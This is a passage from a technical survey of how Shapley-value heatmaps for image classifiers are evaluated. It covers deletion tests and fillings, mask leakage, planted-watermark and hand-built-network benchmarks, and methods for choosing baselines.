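| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training image | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Histogram | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Telea | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

Matching fillings are best or practically tied for best in every column, as in the five-by-five table of Schut and colleagues. Mismatched fillings lower the scores moderately here. When the test uses Telea inpainting, Shapley values score 0.47 with the matching filling and 0.40 with the worst alternative, which is still above the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that the filling doesn't dominate the result.

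Mismatched fillings do much less harm here than in that earlier table. This could be because none of these fillings is as extreme as black or white, or because each covers one of 25 large superpixels instead of single pixels. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Shapley values do less well when the deletion test uses diffusion filling. This filling took too much computation for Blücher and colleagues to use it in calculating Shapley values, so no heatmap was calculated with the same filling as the test. Measured as the improvement over deleting in random order, Shapley values scored 0.22 when calculated with training images as the filling and 0.20 with the mean colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one backward pass through the network, scored 0.21. A large part of the lead that Shapley values have in other deletion tests may therefore come from using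 the same filling as the test.

### Masks that reveal the class

Some researchers avoid missingness bias by training a new classifier on masked images and measuring its accuracy. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified another problem with this approach in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A heatmap often follows the outline of an object, so a mask made from the heatmap's top-ranked pixels does too. The new classifier can learn to recognise the class from this outline.

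A network can often classify a CIFAR-10 image from the outline of its mask alone. In one experiment, the masks came from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop (another gradient method) and variants of both. Networks trained on these black-and-white masks, with none of the original pixels, were right almost 80% of the time with the best masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. In a deletion test with retraining, a heatmap that accurately traces the object can therefore get a bad score, because the outline of the deleted area still reveals the object and accuracy stays high.

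Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left-hand side determines the test result, but the test is meant to measure only $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information in the pixels once the mask is known. The last term cancels $I(C;M)$, the information in the mask itself, only if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled image. Filling with a flat colour makes the mask easy to recognise, so the last term cancels almost none of $I(C;M)$.

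Their remedy uses the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which is 0.89 in CIFAR-10 for pixels that share an edge. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those that share an edge with it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If neighbours are missing too, the algorithm solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise to the result. This hides the edges of the mask much better than a flat colour does.

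With a flat colour, the rankings of eight methods under the two removal orders were uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining then had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

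Without retraining, the new filling raised the agreement between removal orders almost as much, from 0.01 to 0.58. A fixed classifier can't learn to use the masks during the test, so this leak can't be the only cause of disagreement. The new filling likely also helped by making the images more realistic. The experiments didn't include Shapley values, but any heatmap that traces an object can produce a mask that reveals the object's shape.

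### More methods and more baselines

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether rankings remain stable with more methods and baselines. They ran deletion tests for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet images. The 11 baselines included flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, and it was equally unstable for a vision transformer.

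Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability. At each step, they measured how far the image was from the training data as the distance between the network's internal features for it and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Every insertion curve starts from an image that contains only the baseline, and a heatmap scores higher the sooner it turns that image into something the network recognizes. Methods can agree on which pixels do this without correctly identifying the ones that mattered in the original photograph.

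The instability doesn't require a deep network. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. A pixel removed early stays removed for the rest of the test, so the best order starts with the largest $w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and three other methods produce this order:

- Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value;
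- Occlusion, which hides one pixel at a time;
- RISE, which averages the outputs for many random masks.

For a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels, they conclude that the best order starts with the largest $w_i$. That would favour saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image). The proof has a sign error. The noise brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the output when the weight is positive. Starting with the largest weights therefore makes the deletion curve rise, and the best order is the reverse. This order still depends only on the weights, not the pixel values, so their broader conclusion that two fillings can require different orders for the same classifier still holds.

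For a linear classifier, ranking pixels by their Shapley values gives the best deletion order when the deletion test and the Shapley values use the same fixed baseline, because the pixels' contributions add up.

### Removing information or staying realistic

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes the information in a region and keeps the image close to the training distribution. They measured removal by how far the classifier's raw scores fell as the baseline replaced more of the image. None of the existing baselines did both well, and those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

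Realistic inpainting creates a different problem, because it can restore the evidence that a deletion test removes. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The heatmap correctly marks the snow, and the deletion test removes it, but the inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with snow again. If the test removes the dog instead, the model may fill the gap with more snow and strengthen the evidence for "husky". In another example, one heatmap selected scattered random pixels and another selected a structured region. The diffusion model restored much the same picture from both, so their deletion scores were identical.

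This example exposes a weakness in the score $R$ that Blücher and colleagues use to identify reliable fillings. $R$ is high when a filled image still contains evidence for the original class, which happens when the filling restores the hidden content. A filling that always restored the photograph perfectly would have the highest possible $R$, but it would make the test useless because the deletion and insertion areas would be equal, giving every heatmap a symmetric score of zero. A high $R$ can therefore come from either realistic filling or failure to remove anything.

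Picard and colleagues propose a baseline that depends on the classifier and stays the same for every photograph. They search for an image that produces zeros in the last layer of features before the class scores. The search keeps the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, which helps the image look natural, and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

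Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image. The images differed greatly across nine networks, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another. The new baseline removed more information than existing ones while staying closer to the training data.

The whole baseline image produces zero features, but a piece of it next to half a dog may not, so the baseline isn't necessarily neutral in a half-masked photograph. Picard and colleagues also note that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image. They show that their baseline improves the trade-off, but not that it ranks attribution methods correctly.

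They dispute the claim that the symmetric score removes the disagreement. In their test of 10 baselines, 12 methods and 14,000 heatmaps, its rankings still changed with the baseline. In the main text they say only that it doesn't entirely solve the problem, but in an appendix they call it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference between their result and that of Blücher and colleagues to the earlier study's fillings, which they think removed too little information. This explains only part of the difference, because those fillings included pieces of training images, which made the original class disappear quickly. Ranking twelve methods instead of six also makes it more likely that some close scores will switch order. Together, the two experiments suggest that the symmetric score is an improvement, but that how much it helps depends on the methods and fillings compared.

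Some specialised tasks offer a way around the trade-off. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, studied a classifier that detects cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy tissue and used it to replace the regions that a heatmap marked as important. Because the model was trained without examples of cancer, it is unlikely to put a tumour back. The test then has a clear medical meaning, since it measures how the prediction changes when healthy tissue replaces the marked region.

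Afshar and colleagues report that their procedure improved a standard measure of visual similarity almost twice as much as the best existing filling did, and raised the precision with which the test predicted the performance of explanation methods from 42% to 71%. The procedure is built around class activation maps, a family of coarse heatmaps from a network's late layers, so the results provide little direct evidence about Shapley values. It also requires a natural opposite of the thing being explained, such as healthy tissue for a tumour, which a toucan in an ImageNet photograph doesn't have.

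### What a good deletion score can prove

When the deletion test and the Shapley calculation use the same filling, a good score is mainly a check on the calculation. It shows that replacing the top-ranked pixels with that filling lowers the output quickly. If a Shapley heatmap does no better than a random ordering in this test, it was probably computed from too few samples, or the pixels interact too strongly for one number per pixel to describe them well.

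The deletion score depends only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so it can't be used to check the sizes of the attributions. In the brain scan with 16 patches, the Shapley heatmap ranks the tumour patch first and has a deletion area of 0.36, compared with an average of 0.49 for random orders. A heatmap that gave all the credit to the tumour patch would also score 0.36, even though the Shapley heatmap spreads 64% of the credit over irrelevant tissue.

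A good deletion score is stronger evidence when the test uses a different filling from the Shapley calculation. If the heatmap's ranking also beats a random one with several unrelated fillings, both when the most important pixels are removed first and when the least important are, the importance of its top pixels is unlikely to be an artefact of one fill colour. Some of the fillings should remove information thoroughly, because inpainting can restore the evidence that was removed. A poor score with a different filling doesn't refute the heatmap, because a correct Shapley heatmap for a black baseline can fail a test that paints the pixels white.

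## Experiments in which the right attribution is known

To check whether a heatmap is right, researchers have to know in advance which pixels the classifier uses, so some build the data or the network themselves. If they know a classifier relies on a watermark, a heatmap that assigns most of the credit to other pixels is wrong, even if its deletion score is good.

Planting a feature in the training images doesn't guarantee that a network relies on it, because the network may be able to predict the label from something else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test that used images of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the label. The test's designers treated the background as the correct attribution, but a network trained on their images was also accurate when shown only the animal.

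### A mark that the classifier has to use

Zhou and colleagues solve this by randomly flipping some labels. They take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. If $r$ is at least 0.5, a network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $r$. With $r = 0.5$, the bird carries no information about the new label, so a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the mark.

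It could also recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the marked region $M$ as every place where a watermark could appear, and use it for images of both classes. Their score is the share of the absolute attribution that falls inside the region:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

A correct heatmap should score close to 1, however small the region. A heatmap of random values scores roughly the fraction of the image that the region covers.

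They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way on pairs of easily confused species. Besides watermarks, they used blurring around the edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On those networks, SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The results depended strongly on the type of mark, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

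SHAP's results were most convincing for watermarks. The share of attribution inside the watermark region rose steadily during training as the network became more accurate, a trend that was weak or noisy for other methods and marks. The share also rose with the size of the lettering. This is a drawback because the networks also relied on small watermarks, which a person is likely to overlook.

The missing 31% is probably not all misplaced credit. Suppose the attributions inside the region are all positive and add up to 0.9, while small positive and negative values elsewhere add up to zero but their absolute values add up to 0.4. The score is then 0.9/1.3, or 69%, although the rest of the image gets no net credit. Some noise of this kind is likely because Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, with its default settings, and it estimates each heatmap from random samples. A network can also label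 every image correctly while its output varies a little with the bird, so some credit outside the region may be correct. But neither explanation accounts for the large differences between types of mark.

### How much credit the birds deserve

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is evidence for the new label as well, and the network may use both. Zhou and colleagues work out how much credit the mark should then receive. They treat the marked region $M$ and the rest of the image $O$ as two players, with the network's accuracy as the payoff. With nothing available, accuracy is 1/2, and with the whole image it is $p$. The mark alone also gives $p$, because it matches the new label perfectly, and the rest of the image alone gives at most $r$. The Shapley values therefore satisfy

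$$\phi_M \ge \tfrac12\bigl[(p - \tfrac12) + (p - r)\bigr], \qquad \phi_O \le \tfrac12\,(r - \tfrac12).$$

The attributions add up to $p - \tfrac12$, so the mark's share of the total is at least $(2p - r - 0.5)/(2p - 1)$. For a perfect classifier, this lower bound is $1.5 - r$, which falls from 1 at $r = 0.5$ to 0.7 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.5 at $r = 1$.

Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. For watermarks, the share of SHAP attribution inside the region fell as $r$ rose, as expected. There was no such trend for the other marks. The researchers find it concerning that many heatmaps, even those from a method that approximates Shapley values, are inconsistent with the Shapley axioms.

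This conclusion is too strong for SHAP, because the range comes from a different value function. Zhou and colleagues calculate how accurate the network's predictions would be if it couldn't tell apart images that agree on the visible part, which is a conditional value function. They don't black out the hidden part because the network might respond to the result in unreasonable ways. GradientSHAP draws its background images without regard to the visible pixels, as marginal values do. The difference is largest at $r = 1$, where all the original labels are intact and the network doesn't have to use the mark. If the network ignores the mark, the mark's marginal value is zero, but the range still gives it at least half the credit because it predicts the label perfectly. A heatmap outside the range can therefore satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. The results at $r = 0.5$ don't have this problem,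 because the bird and the mark are then unrelated and both value functions should give nearly all the credit to the marked region.

More recent work also reports that heatmaps miss planted shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods miss. Their claim is about conventional methods in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Shapley values.

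### A network with hand-set weights

Label reassignment guarantees that a network uses the mark, but not that it uses the whole mark. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the shapes separately, it still classified the ones near the edge correctly but could only guess from the central ones. This objection applies to pixel-by-pixel comparisons but not to the score of Zhou and colleagues, which counts credit anywhere inside the region.

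Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a network by hand. Its task is to say which of several colours covers the most pixels. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background with red, green and blue values of (20, 20, 20). The network recognises a brightness value $N$ with

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr),$$

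where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only when $x = N$. Three such detectors together recognise one exact colour. Later layers count its pixels, and a final step turns the counts into class probabilities. The right attribution is therefore positive and equal for all pixels of the winning colour, negative for pixels of the other three, and zero for the background.

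Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour other than these five and connected them at random to the counting layers. This was meant to imitate how unpredictably trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. Black is one of the unfamiliar colours, although it looks almost the same as the background.

With the true background colour as the baseline, Integrated Gradients passed the test, which requires a score of at least 0.5 for overlap with the right pixels. With a black baseline, which differs from the true colour by only 20 levels out of 255, it failed and gave random positive and negative values to the background. The success is partly built in, because the factor $x_i - b_i$ is zero for every background pixel when the baseline matches the background. The failure is more informative, because it shows that a small error in the baseline can change the result.

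DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong, even giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs but failed when they scored positive or negative pixels separately. Exact Shapley values would have the right signs everywhere if the baseline were the true background colour. Every masked image would then contain only familiar colours. Adding a pixel of the winning colour would raise that class's probability in every coalition, and adding a pixel of another patch's colour would lower it. Zhang and colleagues used a black baseline, so the wrong signs could come from that baseline, from DeepSHAP's layer-by-layer approximation, or from both.

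Insertion and deletion tests, both of which painted the missing pixels black, were also checked against the known pixels. Across eight attribution methods, the rank correlation with the correct ranking was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, and with only eight methods even 0.47 could easily be chance. Integrated Gradients came first in both tests but seventh on the known pixels. According to the main text, its standard version uses a black baseline, so it probably benefited because the baseline matched the replacement color, as the ResNet50 heatmaps did. DeepSHAP came last in insertion, second in deletion and fifth on the known pixels.

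In a simpler network with a black background, where black replacements were familiar, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98. The task and test details also differed, so unfamiliar colours may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 and 0.61 for a version of the colour-counting network meant to avoid the effect of unfamiliar colours. That comparison is weak because they scored this version against a different set of pixels and acknowledge in an appendix that it was still susceptible to the effect.

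### Outliers among twenty correlated features

Neither of these image experiments varies the correlation between pixels. Two experiments on synthetic features examine correlation more directly, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. For an ordinary point, they chose 0 or 1 with equal probability and set all 20 features to that value plus a little noise. One point in a hundred was an outlier, with its first five features near the opposite value from the other 15. They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, which classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

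Marginal explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Frye and colleagues sampled directly from the known formulas that had generated the data, so a poorly estimated distribution can't explain these results.

They trace the errors to spliced inputs. For example, an outlier might have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, with ten of the fifteen visible. If the marginal calculation fills in the hidden features from a point whose features are all near 0, the result has ten features near 1 and ten near 0. It looks like an outlier, although nothing visible is unusual. The conditional calculation nearly always fills in the hidden features with values near 1.

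An idealised detector that outputs 1 if the features disagree and 0 if they agree shows the size of the effect. This example ignores the noise and the rare outliers in the background data. In the conditional calculation, the output stays at 0 until both groups are visible, and the feature that reveals the disagreement gets all the credit. The first visible feature belongs to the group of fifteen three times in four, and in those cases the credit goes to the group of five, which therefore gets 0.75 in total. In the marginal calculation, half of the fillings already disagree with the first visible feature, whichever it is. That feature gets 0.5, and the feature that reveals the real disagreement gets the other 0.5.

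| Value for the outlier | Each of the first five | Each of the other fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| Marginal | 0.100 | 0.033 |

Conditional and marginal values both rank the first five features highest here, but the ratio is nine to one for conditional values and only three to one for marginal ones. Noise and the uneven scores of a real detector can probably change the ranking more easily when the gap is smaller. The criterion is also strict, because a single misplaced feature counts as an error. A random ranking would meet it only once in 15,504 attempts, so marginal values did far better than chance even at the highest noise level.

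### A feature that the model never uses

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses the model from the earlier two-pixel example, which outputs its first feature and ignores the second. The two features have a correlation of 0.85, and the paper takes zero as the right attribution for the second. Among 500 data points, the second feature never ranked first by marginal Shapley values, but it ranked first by conditional values for more than 30%.

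The unused feature's conditional value is $\rho x_2/2$, as given earlier, so the error grows with the correlation $\rho$. The unused feature receives more credit than the first feature whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$, which happens with probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation | Average size of the unused feature's value | Share of points where it ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
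| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0.34 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 40% |
| 1 (limit) | 0.40 | 50% |

The calculated 32% agrees with the experiment. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, which would give 35% in this model. Taufiq and colleagues varied the correlation in further experiments and found that conditional values were highly sensitive to it.

Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model so that, outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data, it adds five times the second feature to its output. Its measured error on the test data was still zero, but marginal values now ranked the second feature first for more than half of the points. They count this ranking as an error because the feature has no effect on realistic inputs. However, the altered model does use the feature outside that region, and the marginal values reflect that.

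In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments on real data, marginal and conditional Shapley values failed on the same classifiers. For records of criminal defendants, they built a classifier that used only race on realistic inputs. On unrealistic inputs, it used two added columns that were strongly correlated with race. Both marginal and conditional values ranked the added columns first for more defendants than they did race. Marginal values failed because of the unrealistic inputs, and conditional values failed because of the correlation. The result was the same with data on crime in American communities. Taufiq and colleagues designed these classifiers to mislead, so the experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They propose calculating marginal values using only realistic inputs.

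### Two definitions of the right answer

Frye and colleagues define the right attribution from the data. In their outlier task, it goes to the first five features because they make the point unusual. Frye and colleagues didn't check separately which features the isolation forest relied on most. Taufiq and colleagues define the right attribution from the model. In their two-feature task, it is zero for the second feature because the model's formula leaves that feature out, even though the feature is good evidence about the output. Each definition suits the kind of Shapley value that did better in its experiment.

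Chen and colleagues described this choice between explaining the model and explaining the data. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the choice would matter for images. A cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, a general hospital doesn't, and most of the cancer cases come from the centre. The timestamp then belongs in an explanation of the data even if the classifier ignores it.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that follow students' learning, treats correlation between features as a property of students' behavior that a better estimator couldn't remove. Correlation between features is likewise a property of photographs. In Taufiq and colleagues' example, better estimates of conditional values would not make the unused feature's value zero, because its exact value isn't zero.

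### From planted marks to photographs

A method that finds a planted watermark may still divide credit badly among the features of a natural photograph. A planted mark has a known outline and, at $r = 0.5$, is unrelated to the rest of the picture. In a natural photograph, the evidence for "egret" may be spread over the plumage, the bird's shape and the water, which overlap and occur together.

The hand-built network is also unusual in that its detectors stop responding if a colour value changes by a single level, whereas trained networks usually respond more gradually. Methods that rely on gradients may therefore do worse on it than on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues present their test as a way to catch methods that fail and don't claim that a method that passes will be reliable elsewhere.

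The synthetic experiments are also a best case for conditional values, because the researchers could sample from the exact distributions. With photographs, the distributions must be estimated and errors are unavoidable. The outlier task doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with those errors.

The image experiments tested GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, not exact Shapley values, and neither experiment compared several baselines for these methods. Users can make some of the missing comparisons with their own data. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run in which developers train a model that has to use a known feature, then check whether the attribution method they plan to use highlights it. A hospital worried that its classifier relies on timestamps could stamp some of its own X-rays, reassign the labels so that a new classifier has to use the stamps, and compare several baselines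 on that classifier before explaining the real one.

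## Tests of better baselines

A developer who compares several baselines on a classifier with a known answer still has to decide which baselines to try. Some researchers have proposed rules for this choice that change only the baseline or background set, not the Shapley formula.

### Removing the joint effects of hidden pixels

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, want a baseline that removes the effects of the pixels it hides and creates no new ones. They don't require it to look realistic. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. Hiding the forehead should remove the whole effect of that combination, but if the baseline only blurs the forehead, part of the effect may survive. If the baseline paints all three parts black, the network may respond to the new black shape.

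They measure these effects with Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a group of pixels $S$ is what the group adds to the output jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups add:

$$U_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For two pixels, this is the output with both visible, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of the group:

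$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{U_S}{|S|}.$$

Their example is the function $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ with the input (3, 4), for which the output is $w$. The table compares two pairs of baseline values:

| | Baselines (2, 3) | Baselines (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividend of the empty group | 0 | $2w$ |
| Dividend of $p$ alone | 0 | $-4w$ |
| Dividend of $q$ alone | 0 | $-3w$ |
| Dividend of $p$ and $q$ together | $w$ | $6w$ |
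| Shapley value of $p$ | $w/2$ | $-4w + 3w = -w$ |
| Shapley value of $q$ | $w/2$ | $-3w + 3w = 0$ |

Ren and colleagues regard 2 and 3 as the correct baselines because setting either pixel to its baseline makes the product zero, which removes the joint effect. With baselines of 1, the same function appears to contain four effects, because $x_p - 2$ is rewritten as $(x_p - 1) - 1$ and $x_q - 3$ as $(x_q - 1) - 2$. Their product expands into four terms, one for each group in the table.

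The general theorem concerns a product $w\prod_{j \in S}(x_j - \delta_j)$, whose correct baselines are the $\delta_j$. If $m$ of the baselines are wrong, up to $2^m$ groups have non-zero dividends, and $\binom{m}{k-|S|+m}$ of them have $k$ members. For the bird's head, three wrong baselines turn one effect of three parts into eight effects: the original group, three pairs, three single parts and the empty group.

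By this standard, black is the right baseline for the earlier two-patch classifier, $f = x_1 x_2$, because it leaves a single joint effect, while white leaves four. The standard provides a reason to prefer one baseline over another, which the Shapley axioms don't. It relies on Occam's razor, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because they assume that the simplest description of the network is closest to how it works.

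A network rarely computes a single product, however, so one pixel may need different baselines for different effects. In $f = x_1 x_2 + (x_1 - 1)x_3$, a baseline of 0 for pixel 1 removes its joint effect with pixel 2 but not its joint effect with pixel 3, and a baseline of 1 does the opposite. Each pixel in a photograph contributes to many effects, so there may be no baseline that removes them all.

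### Learning the baseline from the network

The ideal baseline would leave the fewest groups with large dividends, counted over many images. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of players, so Ren and colleagues penalise the effects of small groups instead. They do this because their theorem implies that wrong baselines break the effects of large groups into effects of smaller ones. The algorithm takes coalitions with few visible pixels, measures how much the network's response changes when one more pixel appears, and adjusts the baseline by gradient descent to make these changes small. For images, it uses coalitions of up to about a fifth of the players.

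This penalty applies equally to fragments of a larger effect and to genuine effects of single pixels. In a linear classifier, every effect belongs to a single pixel and equals $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. The total size of these effects over a set of images is smallest when $b_i$ is the pixel's median value in that set, whatever its weight. The learned baseline would then depend on the images but not on the classifier. For a single image, the image itself is a trivial solution, because replacing a pixel with its own value changes nothing.

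Ren and colleagues compared their learned baselines with four existing ways of filling in missing pixels. They divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and masked random cells. They added up the absolute values of the dividends in the masked image, subtracted the total for an image of white noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means that masking removed most of the original effects and added few new ones.

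| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The zero baseline's ratio on MNIST is above 1, so the masked digits contained more joint effects than the originals, even after allowing for noise. This is possible because blacking out part of an 8 can turn it into a 3. The mean baseline has the lowest ratio of the four existing replacements on MNIST and the highest on CIFAR-10, which counts against recommending one fill colour for every task. The test used only 20 images from each dataset, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be reliable.

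The learned baseline's low ratios show mainly that the algorithm works. Ren and colleagues define a good baseline as one that leaves few joint effects, train their baseline to reduce them, and then score it by how many remain. A baseline could do well on this test and still produce a heatmap that misses the pixels the network depends on.

Their tests on artificial functions provide more independent evidence that the search finds the correct baselines. For 100 random functions whose correct baselines were all 0 or 1, at least 98% of the learned values were closer to the correct value than to the other one. The result hardly changed whether the search started from 0, 0.5 or 1. But they still define "correct" themselves, which matters in one example containing the term $-1.98\,x_6(x_4 - 0.94)$, with both inputs equal to 1. Ren and colleagues say that feature 6 should get a negative value, and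 their baseline gives it −0.06. A zero baseline gives it +0.87, which they count as an error. Yet raising $x_6$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.86 when $x_4$ is 0 and lowers it by 0.12 when $x_4$ is 1. The two attributions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the absence of feature 4 means.

For images, the best evidence comes from a decision tree that classifies MNIST digits and whose structure determines the correct Shapley values. Learned baselines gave correct values for 96.8% of input variables, compared with 93.4% for SHAP's background, 93.0% for zero and 92.9% for the mean. The improvement is modest, and a tree built from explicit rules is much simpler than a deep network. Ren and colleagues also list the large amount of computation as a drawback. Their baseline, like the classifier-specific baseline of Picard and colleagues, has to be learned again for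 each network.

### Starting from a neutral output

A different approach is to choose a baseline for which the classifier gives a specified output. The attributions add up to the classifier's output for the image minus its output for the baseline, so their total is meaningful when the baseline's output is meaningful.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) describes an earlier method by Cosimo Izzo and colleagues that places the baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores two classes equally. Many inputs lie on that boundary, so Izzo and colleagues pick out one artificial point by assuming that the output always moves in one direction as a feature increases. Hentschel objects that this point may be unlike any real input. The method also searches along a single line of candidates, which generally isn't enough to make the scores of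 several classes neutral at once. The assumption about direction is also doubtful for photographs, since making a pixel brighter may raise a class score in one picture and lower it in another.

Hentschel's alternative is a background set of real images that the classifier already scores as neutral. He defines the neutral output as the classifier's average output over the data. With several classes, he takes the raw class scores, subtracts their mean within each image, and averages the results over all training images. The algorithm then

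1. finds the training images whose scores are nearest to this neutral vector, for example the nearest 100;
2. calculates how far their average is from neutral;
3. shifts the centre of the search in the opposite direction until the average of the selected images is as close to neutral as possible.

The user can pass the selected images to SHAP as an ordinary background set.

A large random sample of training images also has a nearly neutral average output, but its individual images may score far above or below that average. The Shapley values for a background set are the average of the values for its members, so the choice of members matters even when the average output is the same. Hentschel shows this with the function $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the average input gives an output of 1. Over a million inputs,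 the attributions averaged 1.68 and −1.62 with a single neutral point as the baseline, and 0.62 and −0.56 with 101 neutral observations, although both baselines have an output of 2.

Hentschel's image test used 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels and a network with 98% accuracy. In standardised units, the average score of the neutral set was 0.16 from the neutral vector, compared with 0.27 for a random sample of 100 images, 0.83 for the mean image and 2.13 for a black image. He also drew the random sample 1,000 times. The resulting heatmaps differed by about 10% of the typical attribution, and two heatmaps shared on average 92% of their ten strongest pixels. The neutral set avoids this variation because it is the same every time.

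Neither result tests whether the heatmaps are right. The algorithm selects images for neutrality, and any fixed choice, including a black image, is repeatable. Hentschel also says that his method doesn't make the masked images realistic.

An accurate classifier gives most training images a clear class, so the few it scores as neutral may be smudged or badly drawn. The problem is likely to grow with the number of classes, because an image has to be neutral between more of them at once. Hentschel suggests reporting the remaining distance from neutral and expects problems with very many classes to need further adjustments. ImageNet, with a thousand classes, would be a far harder test than ten digits.

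The same procedure works with other reference outputs. To explain why a scan fell on the "tumour" side of a threshold, the background set would contain scans that score close to the threshold. With more than two classes there are many boundaries, so the user has to choose which class to compare against. To explain why an image was classified as a 5 and not a 9, Hentschel's rule selects images whose scores for 5 and 9 are nearly equal and higher than those for every other digit.

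### A realistic image of the rival class

The simplest way to explain "why A and not B?" is to calculate attributions for the score of A minus the score of B. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue in *GANMEX* that this isn't enough with a black baseline. The score for B is often near zero for the picture, the black image and everything in between, so subtracting it changes little. In their examples, heatmaps made with a black baseline varied only slightly with the choice of B.

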